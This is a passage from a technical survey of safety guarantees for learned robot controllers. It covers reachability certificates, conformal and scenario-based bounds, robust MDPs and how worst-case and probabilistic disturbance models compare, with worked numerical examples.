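Simulated runs, or rollouts, can also repair a learned safe set. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, start from DeepReach, a program that trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation directly. The network provides a learned value and a policy. If the value at a state is positive but the policy fails from there, the set needs correcting. Their method raises the value that a state needs to count as safe:

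1. Draw $N$ random states whose learned value is above the current threshold, and simulate the policy from each.
2. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failed starting states, and repeat with new samples.
3. If no run fails, stop and keep the states above the threshold.

For example, if runs fail from states with learned values of 0.1 and 0.3, the threshold becomes 0.3. The set then also loses every good state with a value below 0.3.

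When the procedure stops, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining set is unsafe, with confidence $1-\beta$, provided that

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+1\Big)$$

For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$, this gives 75,683 samples per round. Accepting 95% confidence would reduce the number to about 8,000, so near-certainty requires a relatively modest increase in samples. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number. On a car with three state variables and a deliberately undertrained network, the procedure stopped after four rounds.

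One badly misjudged state can force this method to discard much of the set. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) therefore accept some failures and weaken the guarantee accordingly. If $k$ of the $N$ runs fail, the unsafe share is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$ when

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\ \le\ \beta$$

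Setting $k=0$ gives the calculation for runs without a failure. The largest system in either paper, three vehicles avoiding one another, had nine state variables. Accepting failures for this system made the certified set about 45% larger, while the guaranteed safe share fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating predictions on held-out data, leads to the same bound. Suppose a designer draws 99 calibration runs and one new run in the same way. Each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the lowest safety margin, so the new run is the worst with probability 1%. Lin and Bansal proved that the usual form of conformal prediction is a special case of the sampling approach, which control theorists call scenario optimisation. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction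 to calibrate when a filter should switch to its learned fallback policy.

The guaranteed share is an average over the sampled states. If 0.1% of a set is unsafe, those states may all lie near its edge, and a least-restrictive filter lets the task policy take the robot there.

A more serious limitation is that the systems in both papers have no disturbance. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work, and adding random disturbances to the simulations would not cover them. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) simulates random disturbances and obtains a conformal guarantee, but it assumes that they are independent from one step to the next, which excludes a sustained gust. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set can contain a future trajectory with the required probability and still be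 far from the full set of reachable states. An adversary could choose a trajectory outside the conformal set.

### Certificates that cover every disturbance

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, bound the effect of disturbances by calculation instead of sampling. They simulate the learned policy for $T$ steps without a disturbance and record its commands. They then bound how far the real state could drift from this path if the robot repeated the same commands:

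$$\Delta_t=L_x^t\,\varepsilon_x+L_d\,\varepsilon_d\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}L_x^\tau$$

Here $\varepsilon_x$ is the largest error in the starting state and $\varepsilon_d$ is the largest disturbance. The Lipschitz constant $L_x$ bounds how much one step can magnify a difference between two states, and $L_d$ bounds the effect of a disturbance in the same way. If the safety margin changes by at most $L_g$ per unit of distance, the real margin at step $t$ is at least the simulated margin minus $L_g\Delta_t$. The certificate holds if this lower bound stays positive until the robot is certain to be in its target.

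This guarantee is deterministic and covers every starting state within $\varepsilon_x$ and every disturbance up to $\varepsilon_d$, provided the model and its constants are correct. Its weakness is that the drift can grow quickly. With $\varepsilon_x=0.05$ and $L_d\varepsilon_d=0.01$, the bound is as follows.

| Magnification per step, $L_x$ | Drift after 15 steps | Drift after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
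| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.53 | 2.52 |

The drift grows partly because the recorded commands are never adjusted in response to it, whereas the ISAACS filter's reachable-set check includes feedback. A second version of the certificate solves a series of optimisation problems over a tighter set of possible states, which takes longer but can certify more.

The largest test had 12 state variables, the positions and velocities of two racing drones. The first drone had to overtake the second, whose acceleration could differ from the prediction by up to 0.1 m/s². In simulations with random disturbances, the policy succeeded from 88.9% of the states that the network alone accepted and from all the sampled states that the second version certified.

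On real drones, the overtaking manoeuvre worked from all 50 certified starting states tested, after Li and colleagues excluded a few crashes caused by low batteries or motion-capture failures. The disturbance set included neither fault, so the exclusions are fair in a test of the theorem, but the crashes show that the guarantee does not cover every fault that can bring down a real drone.

In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) replace the Lipschitz formula with a sampled estimate. They simulate pairs of nearby starting states under the same commands and record the largest separation at each step. This estimate is less conservative, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic and their model has no disturbance. They tested the method on a simulated drone race, also with 12 state variables.

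Formal verification checks the network's value function against the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses the solver dReal to search for any state and time at which the network violates the equation or its final condition by more than a set tolerance. If dReal finds one, the network trains further. If it proves that none exists, the tolerances bound the error in the value function.

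For example, suppose the network's error is at most 0.01 at the final time and it misses the equation by at most 0.02 per second. Over two seconds, the value can be wrong by at most $0.01+2\times0.02=0.05$, so every state with a learned value above 0.05 is safe for that period. If the equation includes the minimum over $d$, the proof covers every disturbance in $D$. The search takes a lot of computation because the solver has to rule out larger errors throughout the state space.

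### Deciding which disturbances to cover

Even a perfect proof applies only inside the disturbance set. A guarantee's operational design domain is the full range of conditions it covers, including the disturbance set, the permitted starting states and the failure set. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a "social contract between the system operator and the public". Stating the domain in advance makes failures easier to interpret. If a filter's guarantee covers pulls of up to 50 newtons, a fall at 40 newtons shows that the guarantee was wrong, but a fall at 120 newtons does not.

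A safety guarantee can fail if the disturbance set is even slightly too small. In the earlier system $x'=2x+u+d$, with $|u|\le1$ and failure when $|x|>2$, the safe set for $|d|\le0.5$ is $[-0.5,0.5]$. If the real disturbance is a steady 0.55, which is 10% above the bound, the system fails even when the controller starts at $x=0$ and counteracts each deviation as strongly as it can. The state moves through 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 and 1.25, then exceeds the limit at the fifth step, when it reaches 2.05.

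Enlarging the set does not help here, because no state is safe for any bound above 0.5. The designer must use a stronger motor or exclude some conditions from the design domain. An empty safe set can also mean that the designer has included disturbances that never occur, so measuring the actual disturbances is worthwhile before changing the hardware.

### Learning the bound from data

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) estimates the disturbance set with a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted here to measured differences between predicted and actual motion. The model gives a mean and a standard deviation for the disturbance at every state $x$, so the set $D(x)$ varies with the state. If the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the 95% interval is about $[0,0.4]$. Far from any data, the standard deviation might be 0.5,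 which widens the interval to about $[-0.8,1.2]$. The safety calculation uses $D(x)$ in place of a fixed $D$, so the robot can be less cautious where it has more data.

Like Iyengar's confidence sets, the interval is correct with the chosen probability at any single state, but not necessarily at all states at once. The grid also limits how many dimensions the approach can handle, and the largest system Ganai and colleagues list from the framework's published results has two state variables.

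*Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) also estimates the disturbance with a Gaussian process, but shrinks the safe set by a deterministic bound on the estimate's error. Deriving such a bound from a finite set of measurements requires an assumption about how much the disturbance can vary between the measured points.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to find an interval for the unknown dynamics at each time step. Reachability analysis then checks that the system stays safe for all dynamics inside the intervals. The chances of error can add up over time. If each interval has a 1% chance of missing the true dynamics, the simplest bound allows a 20% chance of at least one miss in 20 steps. The training method therefore tries to lengthen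 the period the guarantee covers as well as increase reward.

### Disturbances in a learned world model

These methods need a state with a known physical meaning. A robot arm that works from camera images may use a world model, a network that compresses images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how that state will change. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a safety filter inside such a model, without a disturbance. The filter can prevent failures that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag, but its assurance covers only what the model has learned from its data. When the training data for a simulated car contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if avoiding a collision required a right turn.

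*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* sets two limits on how far the adversary may shift the model's predictions. The changed prediction must stay within a KL ball around the original, similar to an uncertainty set in a robust MDP. It must also give little probability to latent states that look unlike the training data. Without the second limit, the adversary can produce physically impossible failures, such as a block falling off a surface for no reason.

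Conformal prediction sets both limits. To set the radius of the ball, the method records the largest KL divergence between prediction and observation in each held-out trajectory. With 1,000 trajectories and a 1% error rate, the radius is roughly the tenth largest of these maxima. A new trajectory from the same source then stays within the radius at every step with a probability of at least 99%. The method uses one maximum per trajectory because successive steps are not independent.

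The method's first test was a simulated car with three state variables, few enough to compute the correct answer on a grid. The car moved at 1 m/s, and the disturbance could add as much as 0.3 m/s in each direction. The table shows how the size of the disturbance set affected the learned safe set.

| Disturbance set | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 0.0% |
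| Half the calibrated radius | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Calibrated, without the limit on unfamiliar states | 0.0% | 75.9% |

Calibration gave by far the best balance, though its 6.6% error is still large for a safety guarantee. When the filter controlled the car, 2.1% of runs failed with the calibrated set, compared with 21.8% without a disturbance model.

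In a larger simulation, an arm had to slide one block onto another while the block's mass, friction and bounciness varied. With one task policy, 54% of runs failed when there was no filter, and the same share failed with a filter that ignored disturbances. The calibrated filter reduced this to 19% and raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. Without the limit on unfamiliar states, the filter was so cautious that no run succeeded. A real arm then served a fried egg from spatulas with different surfaces, and the calibrated filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

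The block and egg tests varied the physical conditions but did not search for the worst ones. The egg test also used only 50 calibration trajectories, so conformal prediction cannot guarantee a probability above $50/51$, or about 98%. That probability applies to trajectories like those in the calibration data, but the adversary steers the predictions away from them. The adversary also cannot produce an outcome that the world model has never learned to represent.

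### When the robot misjudges its own state

Sensor errors need separate treatment because the Isaacs equation lets the controller choose its action from the true state. Nguyen and colleagues reply that a designer can absorb moderate errors by enlarging the failure set and the disturbance set. This works in the system $x'=x+u+d$, with $|u|\le1$, $|d|\le0.5$ and failure when $|x|>2$. Suppose the robot measures $y=x+e$, where the error $e$ can be up to 0.2 in either direction. The measured state follows

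$$y'=y+u+(d-e+e')$$

where $e'$ is the next measurement error. The robot knows $y$ exactly, so the usual theory applies to it. The disturbance bound rises from 0.5 to $0.5+2\times0.2=0.9$, and the measured state has to stay within 1.8 of zero. The control is still stronger than the disturbance, so the robot can stay safe.

If the sensor error can reach 0.3, the disturbance bound becomes 1.1, which exceeds the control limit, and the calculation finds no safe states. But a controller that pushes the measured state towards zero, as far as its limit allows, keeps the true state within 0.8 of zero forever if the true state starts there. The enlarged disturbance set is too pessimistic because it allows a push of 1.1 in the same direction at every step. Measurement errors cannot do this because each error enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so mostly cancels out.

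*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the controller before the analysis. With a fixed policy $\pi$, the next state in discrete time is $f(x,\pi(x+e),d)$, and the adversary chooses both the disturbance $d$ and the measurement error $e$. The controller's response to each measurement is already set, so its lack of access to the true state doesn't complicate the game. For a neural controller, verification software can bound the commands that all possible measurements produce, which keeps the result sound but may make it cautious.

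Lin and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft following a taxiway with a wing-mounted camera, and to a rover with a neural controller. The method can verify a given controller or compare several, but it does not find the best one. They leave that problem to future work, because the controller would have to account for incomplete information when planning. They also note that one kind of barrier function designed for measurement errors may not exist if the errors are too large.

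Li and colleagues' certificate handles a simpler case. It covers every starting state within $\varepsilon_x$ of the estimate. The robot then follows recorded commands, so later measurement errors cannot affect its motion.

Enlarging the sets helps least when the robot cannot see something at all, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such cases need filters that account for what the robot knows as well as where it is. The world-model experiments offer some evidence that a learned disturbance set can help with milder ambiguity. When the block's physical properties were fixed, so that the remaining uncertainty came from the images and the model's errors, the calibrated filter still reduced failures from 39% to 18% with one task policy and from 35% to 25% with another.

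## What each guarantee says and when the two approaches agree

A designer who has checked a learned certificate still needs to know exactly what it certifies. The methods described so far lead to five kinds of guarantee:

- Robust safe set: some policy keeps the system out of the failure set from every starting state in $\Omega^*$, for every sequence of disturbances in $D$ and at every future time.
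- Robust MDP: some policy has an expected discounted return of at least $V$ under every transition model in the uncertainty set.
- Robust constrained MDP: some policy has an expected return of at least $V$ and an expected cost of at most $b$ under every transition model in the uncertainty set.
- H-infinity control: under some policy, for every sequence of disturbances, the total cost is at most a constant that depends on the starting state plus $\gamma^2$ times the disturbances' energy.
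- Local equilibrium: no small change to the trained adversary lowers the average payoff, and no small change to the trained controller raises it once the adversary has responded.

Only the safe set covers every moment of every run.

| Guarantee | Quantity bounded | What the adversary knows | Horizon | Model needed | What approximation removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust safe set | smallest margin in any run | state and action | forever | $f$ and $D$ | certainty that every state in the set is safe |
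| Robust MDP | expected return | state, and in some versions the action | usually discounted | nominal probabilities and an uncertainty set | the lower bound on return, unless the error has a known limit |
| Robust constrained MDP | expected return and cost | as above, with separate worst cases for reward and cost | usually discounted | as above, plus costs and a budget | certainty that the policy meets its budget |
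| H-infinity | total cost relative to disturbance energy | state and action | unlimited | linear equations and quadratic costs | the bound, where the real system is far from linear |
| Local equilibrium | average payoff in training | the controller's current parameters | discounted, or one training episode | a simulator | even local optimality, if training stops early |

In a robust MDP, rectangularity determines whether the adversary can respond to the agent's action. For the constrained version, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say that a shield can guarantee safety throughout learning, whereas Lagrangian methods cannot.

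### A case where both approaches give the same answer

The safe set and the robust MDP agree on which states are safe if both use the same disturbances and the same objective. Suppose the system has finitely many states, controls and disturbances. For each state and action, let the uncertainty set contain every probability distribution over the next states that disturbances in $D$ can produce. The adversary sees the action and may put all the probability on one of these states. Let the controller maximise the worst-case probability of never failing instead of a discounted return, and let $W(x)$ be the maximum from state $x$. Then $W(x)=1$ if $x$ is in $\Omega^*$, and $W(x)=0$ otherwise.

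Suppose first that $x$ is in $\Omega^*$. The elimination method removes no more states from this set, so each state in it has an action that keeps the next state in $\Omega^*$ for every $d\in D$. A policy that always picks such an action never fails, whatever distributions the adversary chooses. Hence $W(x)=1$.

Now suppose that elimination removed $x$ in round $n$. For every action, the adversary has a disturbance that leads either to failure or to a state removed in an earlier round. If the adversary keeps choosing such disturbances, the round number falls at every step, and the system fails within $n$ steps. Randomising does not help the controller, because the adversary sees the drawn action. Hence $W(x)=0$.

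The equations show the same thing. When the adversary may choose any distribution, the lowest average it can achieve is the value of the worst single next state. The robust Bellman equation for $W$ therefore becomes

$$W(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g(x)<0\\[2pt] \max_{u\in U}\min_{d\in D}W\big(f(x,u,d)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the calculation starts with $W=1$ in every non-failing state, each update repeats one round of elimination.

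For example, the earlier robot on the integers moves by $x'=x+u+d$ and fails at a distance of 3 from zero. When $u$ and $d$ are both between −1 and 1, all five non-failing positions are safe, so $W=1$ in each. If $d$ can range from −2 to 2, the adversary can make the robot fail in one step from distance 2, whatever the robot does. From distance 0 or 1, the adversary can always push it to distance 2 or beyond in one step. The adversary can therefore force a failure within two steps from any of the five positions, so $W=0$ in each.

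Part of the result still holds when the adversary can only influence the probability of each possible next state, for example by setting it between 0.1 and 0.9. The states with $W=1$ are still exactly those from which the controller can avoid failure under every possible outcome, but $W$ can now lie between 0 and 1 elsewhere. *Stochastic Games with Synchronizing Objectives* (2022) proves a similar result for a related class of games. If the controller cannot guarantee that it avoids failure under every outcome, the adversary can cause failure within a limited number of steps with at least some fixed positive probability. If failure takes five harmful transitions, each with a probability of at least 0.1, that probability is at least 1 in 100,000.

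Suilen and colleagues note that algorithms for robust MDPs often assume that every model in the uncertainty set allows the same transitions. Under this assumption, the states with $W=1$ are the same for every model. Better probability estimates can then raise $W$ elsewhere but cannot enlarge the safe set.

The agreement is also specific to avoiding failure. Suppose a robot has to get through a door that opens with probability one half at each attempt. If the robot keeps trying, it gets through with probability 1, but the door could in principle stay shut forever, and an adversary that chose the outcomes would keep it shut. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) states that in games without chance, a player who can win with probability 1 can also win in every outcome, whatever the objective. Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic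 Parity Games*, study games with one requirement of each kind. For instance, a robot might have to avoid the walls in every outcome and get through the door with probability 1.

### Where the agreement breaks down

Discounting gives little weight to late failures. If failure costs 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a state from which the adversary needs 500 steps to force failure has a discounted cost of only 0.007, which is within a budget of 0.01.

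Adding up rewards allows the controller to trade safety for profit, as the robot did in the slow-fast example. In the finite game above, however, a large enough penalty for failure prevents this. Suppose there are $N$ non-failing states, rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and failure ends the run. If the controller takes an action that could lead out of $\Omega^*$, the adversary can force a failure within $N$ steps. The controller gains at most $R/(1-\gamma)$ and loses at least $\gamma^N$ times the penalty $P$, so leaving the safe set never pays if

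$$P>\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^N}$$

With $N=100$, $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, a penalty of 3,400 is enough because the adversary can make the failure certain. In the slow-fast example, failure was only probabilistic, and the penalty needed grew without limit as its probability shrank.

The two approaches also differ in a third way when some risk is unavoidable. Suppose a motor can burn out at any step with a probability of at least 0.01%, whatever the controller does. The probability of surviving forever is then zero under every policy, and the robust safe set is empty, so it gives a designer no reason to prefer one policy over another. A robust MDP with a finite horizon can still rank the policies. If gentle driving limits the failure probability to 0.01% per step and rough driving limits it to 1%, the worst-case chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 90% with gentle driving and 0.004%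 with rough driving.

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues covers both cases. When the violation budget is zero, it allows only actions that keep the system in the robust safe set. With a positive budget, it can also handle systems whose safe set is empty, provided some policy keeps the worst-case failure probability within the budget.

### A small risk repeated for an hour

A probability per step means little without the number of steps. Suppose a walking robot chooses an action 50 times a second and fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step. It survives a ten-second trial about 95% of the time, so a short series of tests would make it look reliable. An hour contains 180,000 steps, and the chance of surviving all of them is

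$$(1-0.0001)^{180{,}000}\approx 1.5\times10^{-8}$$

or about 1.5 in 100 million. On average the robot fails after 200 seconds. For a 99% chance of surviving the hour, the failure probability per step would have to be below about 1 in 18 million.

The guarantee of a robust safe set has no risk per step that could accumulate. But if the real disturbance occasionally falls outside $D$, the risk from those occasions accumulates in the same way.

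### What the adversary sees

The equivalence also assumes that the adversary sees each action before it responds. For example, suppose a robot must pass through a gate with a left and a right opening, and an adversary blocks one side. If the adversary sees the robot's move first, it blocks that side and the robot never gets through. If the adversary has to commit first, the robot always passes when it can see the block, and can pass half the time by tossing a coin when it can't.

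Under state-wise safety, tossing a coin does not make the gate safe, since the robot still fails in half of the runs. Li and colleagues, who introduced DRAC, define the safety value of a randomised policy by its worst possible run, so randomising can improve the probability of success but not the safety value. Even that probability falls with each additional gate, and a robot that meets ten in a row passes them all in only one run in 1,024.

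*Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008) studies games in which both players move at once. In these games, value iteration approaches the probability of safety from above, so stopping early overstates it. The paper's algorithm instead produces a series of policies whose guaranteed probabilities of safety rise towards the true value. Running both methods gives an upper and a lower bound on that value.

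### Games with both an adversary and chance

A designer does not have to treat every disturbance as hostile or every disturbance as random. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, include both kinds in a reach-avoid game with $N$ steps. The controller picks $u$, the adversary sees it and picks $d$, and chance then draws the next state. The best worst-case probability of reaching the target without failing satisfies

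$$W_k(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{in the target}\\ 0 & \text{in the failure set}\\ \max_{u}\min_{d}\ \mathbb E\big[W_{k+1}(x')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $k$ counts the steps taken. The calculation starts at step $N$, when only states in the target have the value 1, and works backwards.

In one of their examples, the state changes by $x'=2x+u+d+\eta$. The controller chooses $u$ and an adversary chooses the disturbance $d$, both between −1 and 1, and the noise $\eta$ is uniform over the same range. The controller has one step to bring the state within 0.25 of zero. From $x=0.4$, it can cancel the term $2x$, but the adversary then pushes the state away by 1. The noise brings it back into the target with probability 1/8. Without the adversary the probability would be 1/4, and if the adversary also controlled the noise it would be zero.

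Ding and colleagues applied the method to two aircraft that might come within 5 nautical miles of each other. They treated the other pilot's turns as adversarial and the wind as random. They computed the starting positions from which the worst-case probability of a conflict within 2.5 minutes was below 1%. Their wind model is a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so no position rules out a conflict completely and a strict safe set would be empty. The method uses a grid, which typically restricts it to about four continuous state variables.

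### When the probabilities are uncertain too

The 1% in the aircraft example is valid only if the wind model is accurate. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Yang, 2017) instead lets the adversary choose the distribution of the disturbance at every step from an ambiguity set. This set might contain all distributions with a given range and roughly the estimated mean and variance. A state belongs to the distributionally robust safe set with level $\alpha$ if some policy keeps the system safe with probability at least $\alpha$, whatever distributions the adversary picks.

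If the ambiguity set contains a single distribution, the problem is ordinary stochastic control. If the set contains every distribution on $D$, the adversary can again choose any disturbance, and the result is the robust safe set for the chosen number of steps.

Yang tested the method on a simulated cooling system that had to keep a temperature between 19 and 22 °C for 90 minutes with at least 95% probability. The designer's estimate of the disturbance had the wrong shape and half the true variance. With a controller that relied on this estimate, the temperature left the permitted range in 1,365 of 10,000 runs, compared with 5 for the distributionally robust controller. Allowing for a larger error in the estimated mean narrowed the range of starting temperatures from which the system had any guaranteed chance of staying safe, while allowing for a larger error in the variance only lowered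 the guaranteed chance within that range.

In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) use a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the observed samples. They tested this method on a heating problem in which the temperature had to reach a target range within 12 steps with at least 90% probability. They repeated the design 100 times for each sample size. The table shows how often the resulting policy met the requirement under the true distribution.

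| Samples | Radius of the ball | Distributionally robust | Samples taken as exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 100% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 99% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 100% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 100% | 86% |

Whenever the robust design met the requirement, it also achieved the highest success probability possible for this system, so the extra caution did not reduce reliability. However, Chen and colleagues chose the radii by hand, and both this system and Yang's have only one state variable.

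For larger systems, Chen and colleagues propose a certificate $v(x)$ that is at most 1 in safe states and at most 0 in failed ones. The simplest version requires that some action keep the worst-case expected value of $v$ from falling by more than a small amount $c$ per step. The probability of staying safe for $T$ steps is then at least $v(x_0)-cT$. With $v(x_0)=0.99$ and $c=0.00001$, this lower bound is 98% after 1,000 steps and falls to zero after 99,000, which is 33 minutes at 50 steps a second.

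A robust safe set can also give a lower bound on the probability of success. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) describes work that picks a bounded part of the disturbance's range and computes a robust reach-avoid set for it. If independent noise falls inside $D$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that withstands $D$ for $T$ steps succeeds with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. For normally distributed noise and a 95% chance of success over 50 steps, $D$ must extend to about 3.3 standard deviations. For the same chance over an hour at 50 steps a second, which is 3,600 times as many steps, $D$ must extend to about 5.1 standard deviations, only about half as far again.

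### The dispute over conservatism

Critics of worst-case design mainly object that it ignores how likely disturbances are, which can make it far too cautious. Suppose 100 gusts can each move a drone by up to 1 centimetre in either direction, and the controller makes no correction. The worst case is a drift of 100 centimetres. If the gusts are independent and uniformly random, the drift stays below about 19 centimetres in 99.9% of runs, so a drone that keeps a metre away from the walls wastes most of that space. Yang makes this objection, as do Chen and colleagues, and Ganai and colleagues call random dynamics "a more reasonable setting". Suilen and colleagues apply the same criticism to robust MDPs that treat likely and unlikely models alike. They suggest that a designer with years of weather records could ask for the probability that a drone can fly safely on a random day.

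Defenders of worst-case methods reply that the probabilities may be wrong, as they would be for this drone in a steady wind from one side. Yang's cooling test supports this reply. Yang criticises worst-case methods but considers them a natural choice when nobody is continuously collecting data on the disturbance.

The two experiments are good evidence against treating an estimated distribution as exact. However, neither compares the distributionally robust controller with a fully worst-case one, so they do not show how much performance a worst-case design would have lost.

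The case for a worst-case bound is stronger when a system must be highly reliable over long periods. In the one-hour calculation above, the probability that the noise exceeds the bound must be below about 1 in 3.5 million per step. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 10 million independent measurements, all within the bound. At 50 measurements a second, that is 58 hours of data, and far more if successive measurements are correlated, as they are in a gust. In such cases, a known physical limit, such as the maximum force of a motor, is more trustworthy than the tail of a fitted distribution.

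Designers can also assume the worst case for only some disturbances. Ding and colleagues, for example, treated the other pilot as an adversary but not the wind.
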